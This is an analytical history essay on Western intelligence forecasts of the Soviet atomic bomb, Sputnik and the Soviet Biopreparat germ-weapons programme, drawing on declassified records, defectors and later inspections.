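The analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the wartime bomb project. They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through scientific papers, with some help from spies. But Stalin's security police ran the Soviet programme deep inside the country, and by March 1948 CIA field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out. The analysts instead based their estimates on uranium supply, industrial capacity and the time each stage had taken the United States.

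ORE based its earliest date for a Soviet bomb on the American timetable. In June 1947 it judged that the Soviets had enough uranium metal for only a very small test reactor, like the one Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The United States tested its first bomb a little over 31 months later, on 16 July 1945. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, which ORE called the "absolute lower limit".

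Steury thinks American experience was a bad guide because it made no allowance for what the Soviets gained from espionage, from German specialists and from knowing for certain that a bomb would work. But the dates suggest that the method worked better than he allows. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, and the bomb test followed about 32 months later, within roughly three weeks of the American interval. This could be partly luck, with stolen designs speeding the work up while poor ore slowed it down. Still, ORE's supposed worst case was only about four months off. The error arose because the Soviet reactor had already started up five months before ORE wrote the report, so the wrong starting point did more harm than the mirror-imaging.

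The most likely date for a Soviet bomb slipped to 1953 largely because the Soviets seemed short of uranium. The United States and Britain controlled most of the world's high-grade ore, which is at least half uranium, while the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that might help the Soviet program. ORE based its estimate of Soviet reserves on prewar geological surveys and did not know that by 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals.

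Calcium production in the Soviet zone of Germany offered a way to check on the Soviet bomb program. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld reported that the works had started making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no use except to separate uranium metal from its ore. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it leaving for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where a German team was producing uranium. Wartime aerial photographs of the works were consistent with the engineer's production figures.

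That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. ORE's analysts therefore wrote in June 1947 that the Soviets appeared to be building two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves was too small to support a project of that size, and they took this as a sign that something was wrong with the project. They could just as well have concluded that the estimate was too low. Henry Lowenhaupt, a CIA scientist at the time, blamed hubris. Steury suggests that people trained on hard data may not have known what to do with a spy's report.

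In July 1948 the CIA raised its estimates of uranium reserves and of the future Soviet stockpile, which it now put at a maximum of 50 bombs by 1955 if the first one came early. It still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for the first bomb.

More evidence in 1949 did not help much. A reactor that makes plutonium from natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down, and the Soviets could use either heavy water or very pure graphite. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department called it the first in which reliable intelligence supported what had been "educated guesses". This intelligence proved that the Soviets had begun a large programme to make heavy water. If they were relying on heavy water alone, they could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Nobody had picked up even a low-grade rumour of reactor graphite, though the department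 added that analysts could not rule it out. The Soviets did have a heavy water programme, but they used graphite for their first bomb, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains.

The same note mentions a better clue, a finished chemical plant that looked like one for extracting plutonium. Because of this plant, mid-1950 remained the earliest date. But the department also offered a less alarming explanation: the Soviets might have built the plant before they had anything to process in it, as the Americans had done during the war.

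Steury also suggests that ORE may not have been paying enough attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the Soviet bomb. Its staff were busy with Berlin, the Italian elections and the broader question of whether Moscow meant to attack the West. They correctly thought it did not.

### Spies and captured Germans

Until at least July 1950, ORE did not believe that the Soviets had gained anything by spying on the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. By then the British had arrested Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and passed its secrets to Moscow. American codebreakers had found him, under the cover name REST, in Soviet intelligence messages from 1944. According to a summary by their agency, AFSA (1950), the FBI and British intelligence did not identify REST until August 1949, the month of the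 Soviet test.

Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, the test would have come between August 1950 and August 1951. That is close to the British forecast of January 1951 and just within the period the CIA had thought possible, but still roughly two to three years before the CIA's forecast of mid-1953. Espionage therefore accounts for roughly a quarter to a half of the CIA's error, and the uranium mistake probably explains much of the rest.

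The German contribution was less secret. In 1946 the Soviets took the physicist Adolf Krebs to Elektrostal for a job interview and then let him go home. He crossed into western Berlin and described what he had seen. Other Germans wrote letters to their families, which Western intelligence intercepted. ORE knew roughly who was there, but judged that the shortage of good uranium ore offset whatever the Soviets had gained from Germans or from spies.

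*German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) shows how much effort the Soviets put into searching Germany for people, documents and equipment. They sent close to 40 of their atomic scientists there in 1945, when their only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. A smaller team in Austria brought back nearly 340 kilograms of uranium metal. Soviet industry had made its first kilogram only the previous autumn.

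Oleynikov, who had worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre, concludes that the Soviets could have built a bomb without German help, but that the help sped up the work. The CIA later estimated that the Germans at Elektrostal had probably brought uranium metal production forward by 6 to 12 months. By the Soviets' own account, captured uranium saved at least a year. Adding these savings to each other and to the year or two from espionage would exaggerate the total. They overlap, because a project that gets its bomb design early still has to wait for its plutonium.

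According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, two analysts at RAND, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, found that Soviet atomic work had begun at about the same time as the American work, not after the war as most people believed. The analysts, Melville Ruggles and Arnold Kramish, wrote that perhaps people should have been surprised that it took so long. That suggestion goes too far, since the Soviet Union had only a kilogram or so of uranium metal in late 1944, so it was not close behind the United States. But their finding usefully corrects the idea that the Soviets did everything in four years.

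### A secret kept from Japan and lost to Moscow

The Manhattan Project's security kept Japan from learning how close the Americans were to a bomb, though Japanese experts had guessed that they were working on one. It failed against the Soviet Union, which had sympathisers inside the project, where Japan had no known source. Guards, codenames and censorship work much better against outsiders than against scientists cleared to work on the project.

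At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new and unusual weapon, as the political scientist Peter Grace recounts on SpyCast (2026). Stalin's intelligence service had been receiving reports on the atomic bomb project since at least 1944. The bombing of Hiroshima then revealed that the bomb worked, which no security measures could have hidden. That August, the American government also published the Smyth Report, a technical history of the project.

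Groves had a large stake in secrecy. In his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (April 1945), he argued that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Two years later he believed that lead was ten years. Estimating when a rival will catch up requires estimating how well one's own secrets have held, and the Americans misjudged this. The same mistake could easily happen with stolen AI models.

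### How a filter paper gave the test away

An atomic bomb that explodes in the open throws radioactive particles high into the air. In 1949 the US Air Force was already looking for these particles over the North Pacific, where the prevailing winds carry air eastwards from Asia. It fitted weather planes with paper filters and had the crews change the paper every three hours. The crews didn't know why. Technicians on the ground measured the paper's radioactivity, and anything above 50 counts a minute set off an alert.

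On 3 September a filter paper from a flight between Japan and Alaska gave 85 counts a minute, and another from the same plane gave 153. This was Alert 112, and the previous 111 alerts had natural causes. The staff in Washington could hardly believe that this one was a bomb, because the briefing chart in the room still gave 1951 as the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. They sent up more planes over the Labor Day weekend to find out. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of them above 1,000 counts a minute.

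Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious first report on 9 September. The CIA's *Report of Surveilance* (1949) lists an atomic explosion in Asia first among the possible causes, which also include volcanoes and gases from the American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state. Chemists at Los Alamos and at Tracerlab, a private contractor, narrowed the list. Splitting atoms leaves behind radioactive products that decay at different known rates, and the proportions that remained showed that the atoms had split in late August. The Navy later separated plutonium from rainwater it had collected in Alaska, and the plutonium's make-up pointed to an explosion, not a reactor accident.

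Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Burr thinks Stalin and his colleagues were probably stunned, because they did not know that the United States could detect a test and had hoped to keep theirs secret to avoid speeding up American weapons work.

The Americans nearly missed the Soviet test. The detection programme received only $6 million of the $30 million requested for research in its first year. In September 1949, while the samples were still coming in, a Pentagon review recommended a further cut, and on the 16th the Defense Department's research board ordered a halt to new spending. An earlier committee under Oppenheimer had made a more defensible choice, refusing money for listening devices but approving it for collecting debris, and the debris revealed the test. The sound recordings looked blank at first, but a later review found weak signals that helped to fix the time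 and place.

A government that thinks a rival is years from success has little reason to pay for a system that could prove it wrong. The U.S. detection system existed mainly because Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner who wanted to avoid an "atomic Pearl Harbor", started asking about detection within a week of taking the job in 1947.

### What the four years cost

The Soviet bomb would have ended the American monopoly even if the CIA had forecast it to the day, so the bad estimate did not cause everything that followed. The Soviet bomb was one of several things that pushed the United States towards the hydrogen bomb. It also helped prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for a huge increase in military spending. According to Burr, it also made Stalin more willing to back North Korea's invasion of the South that June.

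A correct date would have given the United States more time to prepare. Planners who read the 1948 memorandum could assume that the monopoly would probably last another five years, but it lasted only fourteen more months. The government then had to rethink its defences in the seven months between Truman's announcement and NSC 68. With the right date in 1947, it could have had two years, though it might well not have used that time well.

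The military danger grew more slowly than the shock suggested. The Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953, about when the CIA had expected the first bomb. Air Force intelligence still overcorrected, judging in October 1949 that the Soviets could drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and fly home. Burr says this assessment had little to do with the actual situation.

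The Soviet atomic bomb is a clear case of misjudging when a programme would succeed. ORE got the date wrong mainly because it had misjudged the programme's scale. It should have inferred from the calcium shipments that the Soviets were processing far more uranium than it thought they had.

### Sputnik and the people who expected it

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik into orbit, a metal ball 22 inches across that weighed about 180 pounds and transmitted beeps. In *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, Ryan and Keeley trace the CIA's repeated warnings that this might happen. In September 1954 Richard Bissell, a senior CIA official, advised that a small satellite was almost certainly feasible within three years. According to a National Intelligence Estimate of December 1955, the Soviets could launch a simple satellite by 1958. A month later, the CIA's scientific office thought they might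 manage it in late 1956 or early 1957 if they spared no expense. According to a further estimate in March 1957, they were capable of launching one that year.

So the forecasts were about right, and if anything the scientific office was a little early. Ryan and Keeley were writing in the CIA's own journal, which has an interest in clearing the agency, but the dates of the documents support them. The CIA's internal reviews were more critical. One in 1958 pointed out that the estimate had said only that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957, not that they would. Another found that the estimate had rested more on educated guesses than on hard facts.

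The CIA never learned Sputnik's launch date in advance. In July Allen Dulles, its director, told the Pentagon that the evidence was too thin even to say when the launch would probably happen. A CIA report on 30 September left the impression that nothing was imminent, because a Soviet scientist at a conference in Washington had said that the satellite was still being tested. The launch came on the last day of that conference. In Ryan and Keeley's terms, the CIA had strategic warning, that something was coming, but not tactical warning, which gives the date. For a satellite, not knowing the date did little harm, since nobody could have shot it down or needed to.

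The Soviets hadn't hidden their plan to launch a satellite either. Shortly after the White House announced its own satellite plan in July 1955, the Soviets said they would also launch one during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme due to start in 1957. In the summer of 1957 one of their scientists told the Soviet press that the launch would happen within months. Newspaper readers could therefore have known most of what the president knew about the plan.

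Yet the public and most of Congress were shocked. William Minshall, a congressman from Ohio, accused the CIA of being "asleep at the switch". He had probably never seen its forecasts, because the agency had briefed only a few senior members, including the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Lehman (2016), in *"Sputnik-like" Events*, puts much of the blame on the government's own publicity. The government had announced plans for an American satellite, let people assume it would be first, and done nothing to prepare them for coming second.

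President Eisenhower had in effect chosen to risk coming second. In 1955 his administration picked the Navy's Vanguard rocket over one that the Army said it could have ready a year sooner. He wanted a scientific satellite separate from the missile programme, partly to avoid delaying the missiles or exposing their technology. He also hoped to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries, which would help the reconnaissance satellites he wanted later. His advisers told him repeatedly that the first country into orbit would win great prestige, and one of them, Nelson Rockefeller, called it a race that the United States must not lose.

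This makes Sputnik an awkward fit for the Hoover criteria, although Langan Riekhof and Lin use it as an example. The criteria require a policymaker to be surprised, and Eisenhower was expecting a Soviet satellite. Congress could count as the surprised policymaker, since it appropriates the money. A better argument for including Sputnik is that Langan Riekhof and Lin count surprise about what a technology will lead to, as well as about its arrival, and Eisenhower was plainly unprepared for how Americans would react. A similar split between specialists and everyone else appeared when people called DeepSeek's model a "Sputnik moment".

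### What the launch proved

Sputnik proved that the Soviets had a rocket that could put a useful weight into orbit, and such a rocket could also carry a warhead between continents. In August 1957 Moscow had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile. When a congressional subcommittee asked about the claim, the CIA could neither confirm nor deny it. After Sputnik's launch in October, the claim was much harder to doubt. The second Sputnik, launched a month later, carried a dog and weighed 1,121 pounds.

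Sputnik did not prove that the Soviets had a working missile force. A satellite, unlike a warhead, does not have to survive the heat of re-entry or land near a target, and one successful rocket is little evidence of how many a country can build. American estimates already separated these stages. *NIE 11-12-55* (1955) dated a missile from the year when a single trained unit could have a small number of them, with production in quantity coming later. Eisenhower also had photographs from U-2 spy planes, which had persuaded him that the Soviets were not far ahead in missiles. Hardly anyone believed him when he said on 9 October that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota".

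Sputnik's launch also did not prove that American engineers were years behind. Once the government let the Army try, the Army put Explorer I into orbit on 31 January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. But Explorer weighed only 31 pounds, and by then television viewers had watched the first Vanguard explode on its launch pad. Eight of the eleven Vanguard launches up to September 1959 failed. These failures did more to strengthen belief in Soviet superiority than anything the CIA had missed.

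### The response

The United States responded on a large scale to a satellite with no immediate military use. Within a few months the Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) to develop new military technology. Congress created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid to train scientists and engineers on a scale the country had not tried before. The National Science Foundation's budget rose by 271 per cent in one year.

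Sputnik also affected military spending. The Pentagon sped up Polaris, a missile launched from submerged submarines, by cutting an attack submarine already under construction in two and inserting a section with 16 missile tubes. The first boats went on patrol in 1960, while a new design would have taken until about 1965. Lehman also lists the growth of the American nuclear stockpile from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967, but Sputnik can only have been one cause. Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the earth in 1961 was a new shock to the Kennedy administration. Lehman's wider claims, such as that Soviet confidence after Sputnik made the Berlin and Cuban crises more likely, are plausible but hard to test.

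Sputnik was a misjudgement of quality, one of the five kinds. The public had thought Soviet engineering backward, and after the launch many people overrated it instead. The intelligence services had made neither mistake, so better spying would have changed very little, but being open with the public sooner might have helped. In November 1957 Dulles advised Eisenhower to reveal that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, which might have calmed the public. Eisenhower kept the reconnaissance flights secret, and fear of a "missile gap" was a central issue in the 1960 presidential election.

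## A banned programme behind a civilian front: Biopreparat

The United States learned of the Soviet bomb test and satellite within days because the bomb scattered debris and the satellite transmitted radio signals. Germ weapons were much harder to detect. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, making or keeping such weapons. Over the next two years it set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical agency but worked mainly for the military. Western governments suspected that Moscow was cheating, but they did not grasp how large the programme was until the director of one of its institutes defected in October 1989.

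### A treaty without inspections

The treaty followed President Nixon's unilateral decision in November 1969 to give up germ weapons, after which the United States destroyed its stocks and converted its plants. Britain had already proposed a ban. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress by a co-author of the standard history, Moscow opposed the British proposal until 1971 and then negotiated the final text with Washington. The two governments removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site inspection.

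Both deletions helped a state that wanted to cheat. Its laboratories could do research legally, and no outsider had a right to see what the research led to. The treaty still has no inspectors. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls verification one of the field's fundamental challenges.

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme to the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention. His co-author Zilinskas describes how the decision came about in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016). Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist with access to the party leadership, knew that Soviet biology had fallen behind and wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new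 drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas is not sure the quotation is genuine. Some officers saw no need for germ weapons in a country with a growing nuclear arsenal, but Ovchinnikov had an ally in Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the existing programme.

Soviet distrust of Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons also helped to justify violating the ban. The Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972 and complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons. Many people in the Soviet programme may therefore have believed in a hidden American one that did not exist.

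American deception encouraged the false alarm. The FBI and the US Army had been passing false information about chemical and germ weapons to Moscow since the mid-1960s. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its germ-weapons work. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg found no mention of them in the Kremlin papers he studied and concluded that they did not affect the decision to break the treaty. However, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), an article about his book with Zilinskas, quotes the two as saying that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of the anthrax work. Both judgements could be right, since Moscow might have cheated without the deception, but on a smaller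 scale.

### How the cover worked

The Soviet Union began by giving the work a civilian employer. The Defence Ministry had previously done it in its own institutes, which were obvious targets for foreign intelligence services. According to *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999), Biopreparat's main purpose was to hide weapons work behind nominally civilian biotechnology and pharmaceutical enterprises. Its real civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the total. A 1974 Soviet decree promoting biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry also gave new institutes and factories a respectable reason to exist.

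The cover story had several layers, which Soviet officials called legends. The open legend was that an institute did civilian research. Some staff were told a closed legend, that it worked on defence against germ weapons, as the treaty allows. Only people with a special "F clearance" officially knew that the purpose was offensive. About 30 of the 4,200 staff at the virus institute in Koltsovo, in Siberia, had that clearance. An outsider who saw through the first story would find a second one that was also legal. Many employees guessed the truth anyway, and a senior Biopreparat scientist later said that only someone very naive could have missed the work's purpose.

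The programme was compartmentalised, so even well-informed people could not see all of it. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses, and Kremlin papers called the subject "special problems". Zilinskas says the programme was classified more highly than the nuclear one because admitting to it would have meant admitting to a breach of international law. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know how the armed forces meant to use the weapons. The newspaper *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the treaty article that set out what was banned.

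The last step was to keep much of the production capacity in reserve. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight standby plants that together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified records, gives an estimate of 300 tons of anthrax in 220 days for the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan alone. A state with factories like these can keep a smaller stockpile in peacetime, which leaves less for a foreign intelligence service to find. Most of the equipment can also be used to make vaccines, animal feed or medicines.

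### How large it was

The figures for Biopreparat's size vary, partly because they measure different things. Kanatjan Alibekov, its first deputy director, defected in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. In *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), he told Congress how many people he had been responsible for. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a larger breakdown, which it also attributes to him.

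| Source | Biopreparat staff | Whole programme | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | At least 50,000 | About 65,000 with the Defence Ministry's own staff | 52 under Biopreparat |
| Alibek | About 32,000 under him | Biopreparat was "over half" | 40 under him |
| Issues in Science and Technology | About 40,000 | About 70,000 | 47 outside the military |
| Leitenberg | No figure | No figure | 40 to 50 in all, plus a test island |

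Alibek's numbers are slightly inconsistent, since 32,000 is less than half of 70,000. He may have left out people who did not report to him. The totals also include many people who never handled pathogens. Davis notes that some of his 52 sites were workshops and garages, and only about 9,000 of the 40,000 Biopreparat employees in the *Issues* breakdown were scientists and engineers. Still, every source describes an organisation with tens of thousands of employees. Davis puts the cost of its first 15 years at 1.5 billion roubles or more, which was modest compared with the cost of nuclear weapons.

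### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

Western intelligence services were poorly placed to see through the cover. Davis recalls that after 1969 Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let their specialists retire or move to other work. He blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's judgment that American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value". Still, in June 1976 a London newspaper reported that six Soviet plants were suspected of germ-weapons work.

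An accident provided the best evidence before the defections. In early April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk in the Urals, after maintenance staff failed to replace a filter. At least 68 people died. The first report in the West appeared that October in a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. Wampler and Blanton's documents show that the CIA had heard a similar story from a Soviet émigré but thought the evidence too weak to blame an illegal store of weapons.

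As more reports came in, American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city. The United States had held this evidence for months, but nobody had recognised it as evidence of an accident until émigrés and newspapers supplied a place and a date.

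By March 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active germ-weapons programme at the site, according to the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The State Department accepted that the accident involved weapons stocks but dissented because it saw too little evidence that the site was still producing them. The treaty also bans keeping stocks, so even the State Department was describing a violation.

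The Soviet government said that people had eaten tainted meat. The Carter administration rejected this explanation (Beecher, 1980, *US rejects Soviet anthrax claim*, Boston Globe). The explanation was not absurd, though, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, came to think the meat story was plausible. Most of the CIA's sources were passing on what Soviet doctors had told them, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped investigate another American charge, that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and the charge turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their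 account in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their account.

He changed his mind after the Soviet collapse, when Moscow let him bring a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993. The team worked out where the victims had been and compared those locations with wind records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military site, in line with the wind shortly before the outbreak. Livestock had died further along the same line.

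Meselson had been wrong about the main question, but he had good reason to distrust the details in the American reports. Some reports described an explosion, and one official summary passed on estimates of up to 2,000 deaths. He and the American analysts kept disagreeing about how much anthrax had escaped. The amount matters because a very small release could have come from legal defensive research. Alibek, however, said the compound was producing anthrax on an industrial scale.

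Sverdlovsk also drew attention to the military side of the programme. The Defense Intelligence Agency's public booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* (1986) describes the Defence Ministry's Chemical Troops in its section on Soviet organisation but does not mention Biopreparat there. The agency may have left out secrets it knew, but Wampler and Blanton conclude that the American accusations of the 1980s, though correct that a programme existed, understated the scale of the problem.

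### Pasechnik's defection and the private protests

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western leaders had imagined. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later inspections, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that London and Washington already had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence by the mid-1980s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, however, call American intelligence of the 1980s only "a little less meager" than before. Kelly worked for one of the governments that had collected the material, which is a reason to discount his praise somewhat. Even he says that senior policymakers didn't pay attention until Pasechnik came forward.

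They moved cautiously at first. President Bush met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at Malta in December 1989 but did not raise the subject. Kremlin papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet officials were already preparing for questions. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier statements that the Soviet Union had never had germ weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the suggestion the next day.

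On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow delivered a joint protest. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the programme the following day, but left out so much that Hoffman says officials were lying to their own president. Two days later the American secretary of state, James Baker, handed the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, a paper about the programme. Shevardnadze said he did not think it could be true, but would check. By August he was telling Baker, "We have no biological weapons," from a script officials had drafted in Zaikov's office. Many of the people involved in these replies knew they were false. Alibekov later recalled taking a written denial to a deputy foreign minister, who said he knew none of it was true.

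How much Gorbachev knew, and when, is less certain. Hoffman thinks Gorbachev's role before Zaikov's letter of 15 May 1990 is unclear. Leitenberg says the Politburo papers prove he knew of the illegal programme while he was denying it to Bush, Baker and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Those papers also show discussions from November 1986 about destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. After Zaikov's letter, Gorbachev could not honestly have claimed ignorance, even if his officials were hiding a lot from him.

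British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. They did so in private because they needed Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and arms control and did not want to weaken him further. As a result, Moscow never had to answer the charge in public. The British press did not identify Pasechnik until 1994, and Zilinskas notes that many people outside the security services first learned of the programme then.

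### The visits and the Trilateral Process

The private pressure won some access. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. Long negotiations over the terms had given the Soviet side time to clean up and rehearse its stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, officials used false quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of parts of the main building. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said weapons-testing equipment was for agriculture. Kelly says the visitors did not get candid accounts of much of the work.

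Moscow demanded visits in return. In December 1991 a Soviet team went to four American sites, three of which had belonged to the old weapons programme. The team saw dilapidated bunkers and derelict filling lines, and claimed that the United States had preserved its capability for later use. Alibekov, who was on the team, defected the next year and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the Western inspectors.

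By then the Soviet Union had broken up. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, and he believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. He told Bush in February 1992 that the American accusations were true. In April he decreed that Russia would observe the treaty, and in May he admitted in an interview that the military had caused the outbreak. Leitenberg says Washington forced Yeltsin to make the public admission. Yeltsin also promised to dismiss the officers who had run the programme, but never did.

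More defectors reported that work was continuing, and in September 1992 Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement that began the Trilateral Process. Russia agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. The three governments also planned six working groups, on matters such as exchanging information about past programmes and converting factories. Kelly says almost none of this happened except the visits, because the talks soon centred on how inspectors might enter military sites.

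Inspectors who visited Russia in 1993 and 1994 found aerosol test chambers, hardened production buildings and space for filling weapons, all of which Kelly treats as evidence of activity after 1975. But they found no "smoking gun". They could visit only four sites in a round, so the definition of a site mattered. Two of the plants shared their grounds with other suspect organisations, and the Russians would open the neighbouring buildings only if the inspectors gave up another visit.

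The reciprocal visits to American sites did more damage. Russian teams asked to see private companies, and the drug maker Pfizer let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The inspections were meant to expose Russian violations, but the experience alarmed the American pharmaceutical industry. Kelly counts the industry's reaction among the reasons the United States in 2001 rejected a draft agreement to add verification to the treaty.

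Meetings stopped in the mid-1990s, and a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996 went unanswered. Western aid programmes later gained access to the former Biopreparat plants, which Leitenberg says now do legitimate civilian work. He reported in 2014 that the Defence Ministry's three main laboratories had never opened to outsiders. Russia has since gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

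### Whether it upset the balance of power

Alibek's account suggests that this large programme nearly shifted the balance of power. According to RFE/RL, he said that the Soviet Union had germ warheads and had aimed most of them at large cities in the United States and Western Europe. Davis also writes that long-range missiles with such warheads were available before 1985.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas disagree, writing that the Soviet Union never completed or tested a germ-weapons system for the SS-18, the missile usually named in these accounts. The delivery systems they found were sprayers for medium bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft. Neither could reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so the likely targets were in Europe and China.

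Their version is more convincing. Alibek helped to run the civilian arm, and Zilinskas says that even its managers lacked the clearance to learn about military plans. The missile claim is also missing from the records of what Alibek told American officials after he defected. Jeanne Guillemin, who worked on the Sverdlovsk investigation, wrote in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Alibek's account of the outbreak rested on rumour and a conversation with a colleague. She was married to Meselson and was defending their own findings, but her criticism fits the other evidence that Alibek, though a strong witness on the civilian arm, is a weaker one on the armed forces.

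But Leitenberg and Zilinskas also relied mostly on former Biopreparat staff, and the Defence Ministry's archives are closed. Their failure to find evidence of a missile system is therefore less conclusive than it would be with full access to the records.

Soviet plans for using the weapons are also obscure. Former scientists could offer Zilinskas only educated guesses, such as that the General Staff might have wanted to attack the survivors of a nuclear war. He and Leitenberg also consider a theory in their book that the weapons were for sabotage or terrorism. The standby plants would have been little use in a short war, since they needed up to a year to reach full production. Some of this confusion probably came from the secrecy, which hid the programme from most of the officials who might have asked what it was for.

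Moscow also could not deter an enemy with weapons it denied having, and its nuclear missiles already deterred an attack. The programme therefore did almost nothing to change how the West behaved in peacetime. It could have mattered more in a European war, because NATO's forces and cities would have faced weapons that their governments had largely stopped thinking about. Davis is right that this was dangerous, whether or not the Soviet Union had missiles to deliver those weapons.

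It is doubtful whether Biopreparat counts as a strategic surprise under the Hoover criteria, which require a major response. Its discovery overturned the belief that the treaty had ended large state programmes, but the response was mainly private protests, inspections and, later, money to convert factories. This was much smaller than the American reaction to the Soviet atomic bomb or Sputnik. By the time Western governments understood the programme, it was well on the way to collapse, and they had more urgent business with Moscow. The clearest lasting harm was reduced trust in arms control.

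### What only insiders could reveal

Satellites could photograph Biopreparat's buildings but could not show what they were for. The Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet called peaceful and military disease research "virtually indistinguishable". A plant full of fermenters has many more innocent explanations than a missile silo or a plutonium reactor. The secrets were the equipment's intended use and the orders and plans, which existed mainly in locked files and people's heads.

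Pasechnik could explain what each laboratory did and which parts of the official story were false. The inspectors used his information to choose the first four institutes and to judge what their hosts told them. Without it, a visitor told that a machine was for farm research would have had little basis for objecting. Kelly calls information from knowledgeable defectors "crucial" to reaching firm conclusions. Satellite pictures helped test the defectors' claims and plan the visits, much as wartime aerial photographs had supported the engineer's report on calcium at Bitterfeld.

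Defectors are limited sources because they know their own compartments best, may exaggerate or repeat gossip about the rest, and their knowledge goes out of date once they leave. Little is known about the Defence Ministry's own laboratories, largely because no comparable source came out of them.

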